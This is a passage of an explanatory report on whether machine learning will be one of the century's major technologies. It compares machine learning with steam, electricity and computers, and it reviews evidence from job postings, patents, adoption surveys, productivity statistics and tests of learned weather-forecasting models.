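Almost everyone would list steam among the nineteenth century's major technologies, but over 150 years it raised output per worker by only about 23%, an average of 0.14% a year. That is close to the extra tenth of a percentage point that seemed too small to count as a major development when applied to the rest of this century.

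Part of the explanation is that growth accounting misses a lot. Crafts left out steam's benefits to other industries, such as larger factories, bigger industrial towns and cheaper shipping. He thinks these gains were negligible before 1850 but may have been much larger afterwards. He also points out that growth accounting doesn't measure how fast the economy would have grown without the technology. Still, the figures are a reason not to expect a major technology to produce an obvious jump in growth, or to use "major" to mean "like the Industrial Revolution", since steam alone accounts for little of the growth even in that period.

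### Electricity in factories

Before electricity, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this engine or wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however many machines were in use. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

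American factories probably first used electric motors in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. This saved some money but changed little about how the factory worked.

"The Dynamo and the Computer" (David, 1990) made electricity's slow start famous. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and 3% of homes had electric light. Electrification took roughly two more decades to reach half of factory power and half of homes.

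The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own electric motor and redesigned the building. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and managers could stop one section without stopping the rest. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) says firms delayed the change mainly because their old factories still worked, so it didn't pay to replace them. Electricity from central power stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

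The gain in productivity was large when it came. David and Wright measure it by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that added labour and capital don't explain. In American manufacturing, this growth was less than 1% a year for some three decades, then more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. It sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause common to nearly all of them.

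Another such cause, besides electricity, was the end of mass immigration from Europe. It helped push real hourly wages 50 to 70% above their level of a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work and keep their best people. British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electricity by the end of the 1930s, but productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37. David and Wright think that American firms' experience of high wages and their supply of high-school graduates explain part of the difference. If so, knowing what a technology can do isn't enough to forecast its effect on a country, even when that country's factories use it as widely as another's.

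### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. About a decade later it was visible there too. Crafts reports these estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for American businesses outside farming, in per cent a year:

| Period | Growth of output per hour | Part due to computing and telecoms |
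|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 1991–95 | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

Growth rose by 0.89 percentage points between the last two periods, and computing's contribution rose by 0.92, enough to account for the whole increase. But computing had already supplied half of the growth in 1974–90, when people were puzzled that its effect seemed to be missing. Its contribution of 0.68% a year was well above steam's highest, 0.38%. American statisticians' quality adjustments to computer prices exaggerate this gap, but by Crafts's rough estimate, correcting for them would not close it. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, had already argued that computing's contribution was relatively large before 1995 and that the real puzzle was why people had expected so much.

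Computers contributed to growth early, but few people noticed because the rest of the economy was growing so slowly. The usual story, in which computers did nothing for decades and then suddenly raised productivity, is therefore only half right. American productivity growth revived only briefly, slowing again from the mid-2000s, whereas the high growth that began with factory electrification lasted, with interruptions, into the 1970s.

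In this period, the economists Jovanovic and Rousseau drew on the analogy with electricity to forecast that growth would be higher in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Robert Gordon disagreed because he thought information technology was less important than electricity. The American economy grew by a little over 4% a year in those two decades and has grown by about 2% a year since 2000. It would now need to grow by about 6% a year until 2050 to beat the old average over the whole half-century. The record so far strongly supports Gordon. David and Wright had warned in 1999 against using the analogy to make such forecasts. They said history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge must come.

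### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can also make a slow start look worse than it is, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). To use a new technology well, firms have to redesign their work, retrain staff and organise their data. These changes are an investment, like a new building, but national accounts mostly don't count them as output.

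A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around machine learning. When they return to their old jobs, the new methods bring in an extra $300,000 a year.

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0m | 0 | $10.0m |
| 1 and 2 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $10.0m |
| 3 onwards | $10.3m | 0 | $10.3m |

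Recorded output per worker falls by 10% and then rises to 3% above where it started, roughly a J shape on a graph. But the ten workers were producing something all along, and the later gain of $300,000 a year is a 15% return on $2 million of investment. The statistics therefore understate productivity at first and overstate it later.

Machine learning should need a lot of this redesign, because most jobs mix suitable and unsuitable tasks, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. If a clerk must spend half the day checking forms and half talking to customers, even a free machine that checks the forms adds no output. Once the firm lets the clerk spend the whole day with customers, the clerk can see twice as many.

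The hidden investment seems to be large. The 2021 paper estimated that counting the investment tied to computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The method infers some of this investment from stock market values, on the reasoning that investors pay more for a firm with valuable methods and skills that its accounts don't show. It would therefore overestimate the investment during a stock market bubble.

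The J-curve is also easy to misuse, because a dip in recorded output may mean that firms are investing, but it does not show that the investment will succeed. If the firm's project had failed, recorded output would have fallen by the same 10% and then returned to $10.0 million. No one could tell from the first two years of output alone whether the project would succeed.

### How many technologies count as major

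History can also provide a base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed twenty-four technologies that transformed societies, starting with the domestication of plants. Ten date from before the steam engine. Another six, including steam, railways and electricity, arrived between the late eighteenth century and 1900. Seven came in the twentieth century: the motor vehicle, the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, lean production (a way of manufacturing with little stock and waste), the internet and biotechnology. The last is nanotechnology, which they expected to have its effect in the twenty-first century.

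If this century also has seven, machine learning could be one of its major technologies while ranking seventh. Being the most important is much harder:

P(most important) = P(on the list) × P(first, given that it is on the list)

Someone who is 70% sure that machine learning will be among the seven entries on the list, and knows nothing else about the ranking, should give it a 0.7 × 1/7 = 10% chance of coming first. A higher probability would require evidence about machine learning and the other candidates.

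The count of seven depends on what qualifies as a separate technology and how each one is dated. David and Wright worried about an earlier list by the same three economists, which also included lasers, and doubted that history was long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggested that some entries were parts of deeper ones. Leaving out mass production and lean production, which are ways of organising work, reduces the twentieth-century count to five. Counting cars and aeroplanes as uses of the internal combustion engine leaves three, and counting the internet as a use of the computer leaves two. But electricity and the internal combustion engine are listed under the nineteenth century and had most of their effect in the twentieth. Dating technologies by when they had most of their effect raises the original seven to nine.

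Under the strictest count, machine learning could be classed as just another use of the computer and left off the list, even though its effects would be the same. It seems more sensible to base the forecast on the size of those effects than on how someone draws up the categories.

### The missing failures

The list contains only successes, so it can show roughly how many technologies become major in a century but not how likely any given candidate is to become one. That likelihood depends on how many technologies informed people hailed at the time, which the list doesn't record. If they hailed ten in the twentieth century and seven made the list, the success rate was 70%, but if they hailed fifty, it was 14%.

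Nuclear power was a candidate. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at around 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. It is useful, but it didn't change industry the way electricity had. Nanotechnology may be another case. It was the only entry on the 2005 list that was purely a forecast, and more than twenty years later few people would consider it as important as the steam engine.

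These failures are imperfect comparisons for machine learning. Nuclear power stations supplied electricity, which factories and homes already had, so they gave other industries little reason to invent anything new. Machine learning already has a much wider range of uses than nuclear power ever did, so it deserves better odds than a technology picked at random from those that were hailed, though how much better is a matter of judgement. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, writes that AI can follow a path like electricity's and create most of its value by spreading through other industries. That is plausible, but we can't estimate the odds from one successful example.

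Leaving out the failures also distorts what people infer from a slow start. In a hypothetical group of ten technologies hailed as important, three eventually become major. One of the three has clear effects early on, while the other two and all seven failures have little effect for decades. A slow start then lowers the chance of success from 3 in 10 (30%) to 2 in 9 (22%), so it is mild evidence against success, though compatible with it.

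Defenders of a slow technology can always ask for more time, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as failure. The obvious tests are whether costs fall and whether the range of uses grows. Computing would have passed easily. Between the early 1970s and about 1990, the price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from over four dollars to less than a cent. Steam would have done worse, and a strict investor might have given up on it just before its best decades. In Crafts's benchmark, a textile mill near cheap coal, a year of steam power cost £20.4 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830.

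The comparison also depends on when each technology is said to have begun. Electricity gave its main boost to American growth about forty years after the first commercial power stations. The same lag would put machine learning's main boost in the late 1990s if counted from the perceptron, a simple learning machine of the late 1950s. It would fall in 2052 if counted from 2012, when a deep neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT. Similarly, computing's revival of 1996 came about forty-five years after the first commercial computers, but only twenty-five after the first microprocessor. The claim that lags are getting shorter from one technology to the next is therefore weak, because it depends so heavily on the start dates chosen.

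The exact lag matters less for a forecast about the whole century than for an investor, because even a lag as long as steam's eighty years, counted from 2012, would end in 2092. But that would leave only eight years for growth to compound before 2100, so machine learning would more likely be a major development of the twenty-second century.

### Will AI spread like other technologies?

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) is the best-known recent case for expecting a long delay. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Progress in methods can be very fast while adoption takes decades, as it did with electric motors. They expect the longest delays in dangerous uses, and one of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to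 infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospital use.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they can call AI normal and still accept that it will be one of the major developments of the century. They reject the idea that it will transform the economy within a few years or escape human control by default.

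The strongest reason to expect AI to differ from these earlier technologies is that it might do much of the adapting itself. A language model can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and train staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project also stresses how quickly doctors and other professionals took up chatbots without waiting for their institutions.

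How much AI would speed up the spread of a technology depends on how much of the delay comes from work that AI can do faster. Suppose a technology normally takes thirty years to spread through an industry, and AI makes some of the necessary work ten times faster. If that work accounts for 70% of the delay, the thirty years shrink to about eleven (30 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.7/10 = 11.1). If it accounts for only 30%, the process still takes about twenty-two years. Even infinitely fast AI would leave nine years in the first case and twenty-one in the second.

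The history of electrification partly supports each side. Much of the forty-year delay came from expensive power and old buildings that were still sound, and a firm that can rent machine learning over the internet avoids most of those obstacles. This suggests that forty years is too long an estimate for office work. But state regulation, hiring and schooling also affected how soon electricity brought benefits and how large they were, and better software can't simply replace those factors. In a hospital or a court, they may cause most of the delay.

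Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes like this one are less about the technology than about how technological change works in general. Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but holds that each successor starts a steeper rise, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Someone who believes that will not be persuaded by how long electric motors took. Fisher and Severini are right that people bring such beliefs with them, but researchers can still measure, industry by industry, how much of the delay AI can remove.

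In a joint essay of November 2025, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, which Silver places at level 8. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. They still disagree about how likely that is.

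## Evidence from job postings, patents, adoption and output

Economists have mostly recognised general-purpose technologies in hindsight, decades after firms began using them. Firms have now used machine learning long enough for researchers to judge it by the usual criteria: wide use, continuing improvement, and new inventions in the industries that use it. Job advertisements, patents and surveys of firms show that it has spread widely and quickly. There is much less evidence so far that it has raised output.

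### Job postings

A firm that plans to use or improve a technology usually has to hire people who understand it, often years before it has a product or a patent. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) therefore looked for early signs of general-purpose technologies in 202 million American job postings, which the company Burning Glass had collected between January 2010 and October 2019. Taska worked for Burning Glass, and Goldfarb had co-written *Prediction Machines*. The journal *Research Policy* published the final version of the paper in 2023.

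The study compared 21 technologies, including machine learning, robotics, blockchain and the gene-editing method CRISPR. All of them had appeared on the consultancy Gartner's lists of emerging technologies since 1995 and matched a skill that Burning Glass tracked. A posting counted as a machine learning job if it listed at least one machine learning skill. It counted as a research job if it listed a skill from one of four groups, such as laboratory research. Goldfarb and colleagues then turned the three criteria into four measures:

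- For wide use, they measured how evenly the technology's postings spread across industries.
- For continuing improvement, they counted its research postings and also calculated what share of its postings were for research.
- For invention in other industries, they measured how evenly its research postings spread across industries.

Both measures of spread use the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if the technology is equally common in every industry's postings, and close to 1 if the technology appears in the postings of only one industry out of many. For example, if a technology appears in 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of four industries' postings, the coefficient is 0.25.

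The table gives 2019 results for nine of the technologies, with ranks in brackets. The ranks are out of 16 because machine learning represents a group of six closely related technologies.

| Technology | Spread of all postings (Gini) | Research postings | Research share | Spread of research postings (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 (5) | 19,772 (1) | 13.0% (4) | 0.60 (1) |
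| Cloud computing | 0.62 (3) | 11,274 (2) | 1.9% (13) | 0.63 (2) |
| Robotics | 0.57 (2) | 6,405 (3) | 6.1% (7) | 0.64 (3) |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 (1) | 6,354 (4) | 1.6% (14) | 0.74 (5) |
| 3D printing | 0.75 (7) | 1,569 (8) | 12.5% (5) | 0.82 (6) |
| Blockchain | 0.77 (9) | 524 (11) | 3.3% (11) | 0.89 (9) |
| CRISPR | 0.95 (15) | 2,609 (5) | 71.1% (1) | 0.90 (11) |
| Nanotechnology | 0.90 (14) | 441 (12) | 40.8% (2) | 0.94 (13) |
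| Quantum computing | 0.95 (16) | 378 (13) | 5.9% (8) | 0.95 (15) |

Machine learning was the only technology in the top five on every measure. Telecommunications was more widespread, but few of its postings were for research. Nanotechnology, the one pure forecast on the 2005 list of transformative technologies, had a high share of research jobs but very few jobs in total, in a narrow range of industries. Machine learning postings grew 21-fold between 2010 and 2019, from 7,255 to 152,002, while the share that were for research barely changed. That share would probably have fallen if firms had already worked out what to do with machine learning and were hiring people to run finished systems.

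Machine learning's rank depends on how one groups the technologies. The five related to it are data science, data mining, big data, business intelligence (reports and charts for managers) and natural language processing (software that handles text). They often appear in the same postings, and 36% of data science postings in 2019 also mentioned machine learning. If all 21 technologies are ranked separately, machine learning falls to ninth for overall spread, second for the number of research postings, sixth for their share and fourth for their spread. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the whole group is relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. That seems reasonable, but business intelligence often involves no learned rule, so the group's results partly reflect older ways of using data.

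The 2010 figures allow a rough test of the method. Machine learning ranked seventh for overall spread among the 14 ranked technologies that had any postings, but third on each of the other three measures. Web 2.0, then a fashionable name for websites built around users' contributions, was more evenly spread than machine learning and had almost three times as many postings, so it would have looked more promising on breadth alone. By 2019 its postings had fallen by more than 80%. In this comparison, at least, research jobs were a better early signal than breadth.

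Job postings are still an indirect measure. They don't show whether anyone was hired, and employers may list a fashionable skill that the job hardly needs. In 2019, for example, 74% of quantum computing postings also mentioned the internet of things (everyday devices connected to the internet), which is hard to explain by the work itself. Researchers may also use a technology without improving it, as most people who use microscopes do. Machine learning's first place among sixteen technologies doesn't show that it has passed some threshold, because nobody has established one. The nearest thing to a benchmark was telecommunications, which earlier studies had classed as a general-purpose technology, but it was already mature by 2010.

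### Patents

Most earlier attempts to identify general-purpose technologies used patents. Researchers looked at how many later patents cited an invention and how varied those patents were, but citations take about a decade to build up. Bronwyn Hall and Manuel Trajtenberg pioneered such measures and found that they contradicted one another. Patents also miss ordinary adoption, since a hospital that buys a program to read its scans doesn't file a patent.

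Sergio Petralia's 2020 method measures how fast a technology's patents grow in number and how many different classes of invention they involve, rather than using citations. Goldfarb and colleagues applied a version of it to 20 of their technologies and found that the patent results largely agreed with those from job postings. Technologies with more research postings, or with postings spread more evenly across industries, also tended to have more patents in more classes. The exception was that technologies with a high share of research postings tended to have fewer patents.

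All four measures of job postings also helped to predict the number of patents five years ahead, beyond what earlier patent counts could predict. Only the spread of research postings clearly helped to predict the number of patent classes. This evidence is weaker than the 100 observations suggest, because they cover the same 20 technologies in five consecutive years.

The agreement doesn't show that either measure captures economic importance, because postings and patents both record effort, and firms can put a lot of effort into something that disappoints. A proper test would compare the 2019 rankings with productivity decades later.

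### How many firms use AI

The postings data end three years before the release of ChatGPT. The longest regular record since then comes from the US Census Bureau, whose survey of businesses has included questions about AI since September 2023. At first, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, and gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI. In November 2025 it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions" (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*), which includes uses such as marketing and bookkeeping.

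Society Speaks' *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023, based on the old question. The think tank EIG reports that this share rose to 10% by September 2025, and that the figure was 17.3% when the bureau first asked the broader question that November. Most of that jump must come from the new wording, so the two series shouldn't be combined. On the broader question, use rose from about 18% at the start of 2026 to 22% at the end of July, according to Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Firms' answers implied a further rise of 3 percentage points over the following six months.

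The old series rose by about 3 percentage points a year, and the new one has risen at an annual rate of about 7 points. Proportional growth has slowed from about 64% a year to about 41%. Both patterns are normal early in an S-curve, when a technology has spread beyond its first users but most firms still don't use it.

Short-term changes in AI use have already misled people. After the November 2025 data came out, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that use weighted by employment had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at the largest firms. But the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees and didn't change significantly among smaller firms.

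Firms' expectations about their use of AI have become more accurate. TechInformed describes a government working paper that compared what firms expected with what they did six months later. In late 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, and it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Accuracy over six months is only weak evidence that anyone can forecast over decades.

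### Why surveys disagree

Survey estimates of AI use in the United States from around the end of 2025 range from 18% to 78%. Some surveys count firms, while others count workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of the workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, AI use would be 0.9% when counting firms and 56.2% when counting workers.

Allen compares the Census Bureau's survey with one of workers and one of business executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses more detailed Census questions and adds a figure that weights each firm by its number of workers.

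| What the survey measures | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function (Census) | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment (Census) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work (worker survey) | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers at firms that use language models (executive survey) | November 2025 | 54% |
| Workers at firms that use any AI (executive survey) | November 2025 | 78% |

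Allen thinks the mix of firms and the unit of counting probably explain most of the differences. The weighted Census figure casts some doubt on this, because weighting by employment raises the Census result from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' 78%. Allen also suggests that Census respondents may assume only substantial use counts, and that executives may feel some pressure to say their firm uses AI. These explanations may matter more than he supposed.

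Surveys with narrower samples give high figures too. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that 61% of service firms in its region used AI in August 2026, up from 40% a year earlier and 25% in 2024. The shares for manufacturers were 51%, 26% and 16%. Both sets of figures exclude firms that used AI only to look up information. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of small business owners who are hardly typical, since they had chosen to take Goldman Sachs's business course. The levels in these surveys aren't comparable, but every survey with more than one reading shows a clear rise over the past two years.

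Use is still shallow in many firms. In the worker survey, 41% of respondents had used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Tran cites a Census survey from February 2026 in which about half of the firms using AI didn't appear to use it for any of the tasks it listed. Even in the Goldman Sachs survey, where 86% used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

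Adoption has also been uneven across industries. In May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and around 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* reports that people are taking up generative AI as rapidly as they took up personal computers in the 1980s. But many people today already own a computer and a phone that can run a chatbot, so trying one costs almost nothing.

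### Spending and revenue

Investment in machine learning is easier to measure than its benefits. Carollo, Crane and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that spending on data centres and their chips has risen sharply, driven by both current and expected demand. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before. Some of this spending is for ordinary cloud computing and other services.

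Developers' revenue has also grown quickly. In August 2026 *The Business Times* reported that OpenAI's sales were running at more than $40 billion a year, and Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion. If the equipment and buildings last five years on average, the four companies' spending for 2026 alone would lead to $145 billion a year in depreciation, before electricity, staff or interest. That is more than the two developers' combined sales, although the data centres have many other customers. The investment therefore depends on revenue continuing to grow quickly.

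Building a data centre also raises measured output before anyone benefits from it, even if its owner never finds enough customers. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports an estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Such an estimate is evidence of how much companies are investing, not of what machine learning can do for the economy. Such estimates also vary with how they treat imported chips, because imports don't count as American output.

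### Effects on firms and workers

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with several steps), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit was flat at 37%. Gains may have grown at firms that already had some, which would not change the share. Gains may also be delayed, as the productivity J-curve describes, or many of the firms' AI projects may never be profitable.

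The American Action Forum summarises similar findings from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, including the United States and Australia. In that survey, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported no effect on labour productivity, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment over the past three years. By contrast, 93% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey reported a positive impact on their business. The two results may be compatible, since an owner who spends an hour less on paperwork would call that positive even if the firm sells no more than before.

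Software development shows that faster work may not lead to much more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match.

Part of this gap could come from the other work that a release requires. If writing code takes 36% of the time and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take as long as before, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77 of what it was. A team can then make 1/0.77 ≈ 1.3 times as many releases, which would match the result even if all the extra code were useful. The downloads are more discouraging, because they suggest that users didn't want much more software or didn't find it. But downloads don't count improvements to software that people already have, so they don't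 fully measure value either.

So far there is little sign that AI has had a large effect on jobs. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found no evidence that industries or firms with more AI use were posting fewer jobs, though it looked at total postings and could have missed falls in particular occupations. In the February Census survey that Tran cites, 2% of employers had cut jobs because of AI. These results are evidence against rapid mass replacement of workers, but AI could still have a large effect on the century by making workers more productive, which is mainly how electric motors transformed factories.

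### Productivity

If machine learning were already having a large effect on the whole economy, it should show up in output per hour worked. Output per hour at American businesses outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are a poor guide because they jump around and officials often revise them, as when the second-quarter figure went from 1.4% to 2.1%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the comparison with a year earlier, which is less erratic.

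Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Over nearly seven years, the difference has made output per hour about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. The period includes three years before ChatGPT, when few firms were using AI, and growth in the latest year was slightly below the average since 2019. If AI were behind the improvement, one would expect growth to have accelerated, and there is no sign of that yet.

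Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI's effects on productivity appear small so far and that the recent pickup probably has earlier causes. They still think AI appears to have all three characteristics of a general-purpose technology. Officials at international bodies see the same contrast. The Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth* reports that Era Dabla-Norris of the International Monetary Fund said there was much less evidence of productivity gains across whole economies so far.

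A real effect on output could be hard to see in the statistics. Suppose that the 12% of workers who used generative AI daily in November 2025 each produced 10% more as a result, and nobody else produced more. Total output would be 1.2% higher. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss when growth can go from 2.1% to 3.6% between one quarter and the next. The statistics are therefore good evidence against a very large effect so far, but we can't use them to tell a modest effect from none.

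### General-purpose technology or investment bubble?

Machine learning could be both a lasting technology and the subject of an investment bubble. Investors lost a great deal of money when telecommunications shares crashed in the early 2000s, yet telecommunications still had the widest spread across industries in the 2019 rankings. A crash in AI shares would show that investors had paid too much, or too early, but it would be much weaker evidence about how people will use machine learning in 2070.

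Customers' behaviour is more informative than share prices. If machine learning is a lasting general-purpose technology, most firms should keep paying for it even if developers raise their prices or investors stop covering losses. Its use should spread from finance and software to industries such as retail, and firms should move from using it occasionally to redesigning their work around it. Productivity growth should then improve in many industries at once, as it did in American manufacturing in the 1920s. It would be evidence against this view if firms dropped their AI tools after a trial and the gains stayed with the companies that make chips and build data centres.

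The evidence on these points is mixed. Adoption keeps rising, and developers' revenue suggests that customers think the products are worth their current prices. But the Census Bureau found that use was fairly steady in many sectors in the six months to May 2026, and that the rises in information and finance weren't statistically significant. A new version of the job-postings study would help, particularly if it showed that industries outside technology were still hiring people to develop their own uses of machine learning, because such hiring would be harder to attribute to cheap trials.

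None of these measures can show how large the effects will be in 2070. If use kept rising by 7 percentage points a year, every American firm would be using AI by about the end of 2037, and the survey could record no further increase. Full adoption wouldn't show how much machine learning mattered, because nearly every firm uses staplers as well as electricity, and electricity matters far more. A survey of American factories in 1899 could have counted their electric motors, but nobody could have used it to predict the rapid productivity growth of the 1920s.

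## Evidence from controlled trials and head-to-head tests

A fair test against the alternative can show how well machine learning works, which a count of the firms using it can't. Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction offer the clearest tests because specialists in both fields had spent decades improving other methods and had agreed on how to score predictions. Trials with office workers, programmers and laboratory novices are closer to everyday use, and their results are more mixed.

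### Weather forecasts

A conventional weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A supercomputer then solves physics equations to work out how that state will change. Learned models predict the next state from patterns in past weather instead of solving these equations.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on 39 years of data from ERA5, an archive that reconstructs past global weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast takes in the weather now and six hours ago, as 227 numbers (temperature, wind, humidity and so on at different heights) for each of about a million points on the Earth. It predicts the same quantities for six hours ahead, then treats that prediction as the current weather and repeats the step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast,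 which takes under a minute on one chip. The training followed the same principle as for the estate agent's rule, with a computer adjusting the model's 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared error.

Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on weather from 2018 onwards, which was not in its training data. They compared it with HRES, the most accurate single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GraphCast had the lower error in 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and number of days ahead. Most of the exceptions were high in the stratosphere, and without the two highest levels GraphCast was significantly better in 99.7% of the remaining combinations.

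Squared error can make a learned model look better than it is. If tomorrow's high in a town will be 38°C with 70% probability and 42°C with 30% probability, a forecast of the average, 39.2°C, has an expected squared error of 3.36. A forecast that picks 38°C or 42°C at random with those probabilities has an expected squared error of 6.72, twice as large. But if the town's record is 40°C, the average forecast never predicts a record, and 39.2°C isn't a possible high. Models trained on squared error tend towards such averages, and their weather maps become blurry several days ahead. To test how much this mattered, Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts by whatever amount helped each most, and GraphCast still did better in 88% of cases.

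Learned weather models have a more serious problem with extreme weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast and two other learned models on heat, cold and wind that broke the records in their training data. The physics-based model HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew as the weather exceeded the old record by more. This is to be expected of models that learn only from past weather, and it matters more in a warming climate.

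Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that this test compared averages with single physical runs, as in the example of the town. They instead compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of likely weather. In 2022, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, against 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, a newer learned model. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based figure down to 9–16%, but the learned models still gave more accurate probabilities. The argument about averages seems right and probably explains much of the disagreement over heat. But the study covers only heat in a single year, so it doesn't address the results for cold and wind.

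ECMWF runs its own learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS went into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version followed in July. AIFS's errors are typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based system. By comparison, a November 2024 upgrade to the physics-based system improved scores by several per cent, which for some scores was the largest gain from a single upgrade since 2011. AIFS is better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones but tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is also coarser, at 31 km instead of 9 km, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based system indispensable for fine detail. In May 2026 ECMWF (2026) upgraded both systems and added waves and snow cover to AIFS, and it found these forecasts more accurate than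 the physics-based ones.

The learned systems still depend on physics-based models. AIFS starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current atmosphere, so ECMWF has to adapt it when that system changes. The American weather agency NOAA also runs learned models, and Jacobs, in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, quotes one of its officials as saying that much of their gain in skill came from training on data produced mostly with physics-based models. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a model that learns directly from satellites, weather stations and other instruments, but it is a prototype. So far, machine learning has provided up to an extra day's warning of rain, which is valuable, though physics-based forecasts were already good.

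### Protein structures

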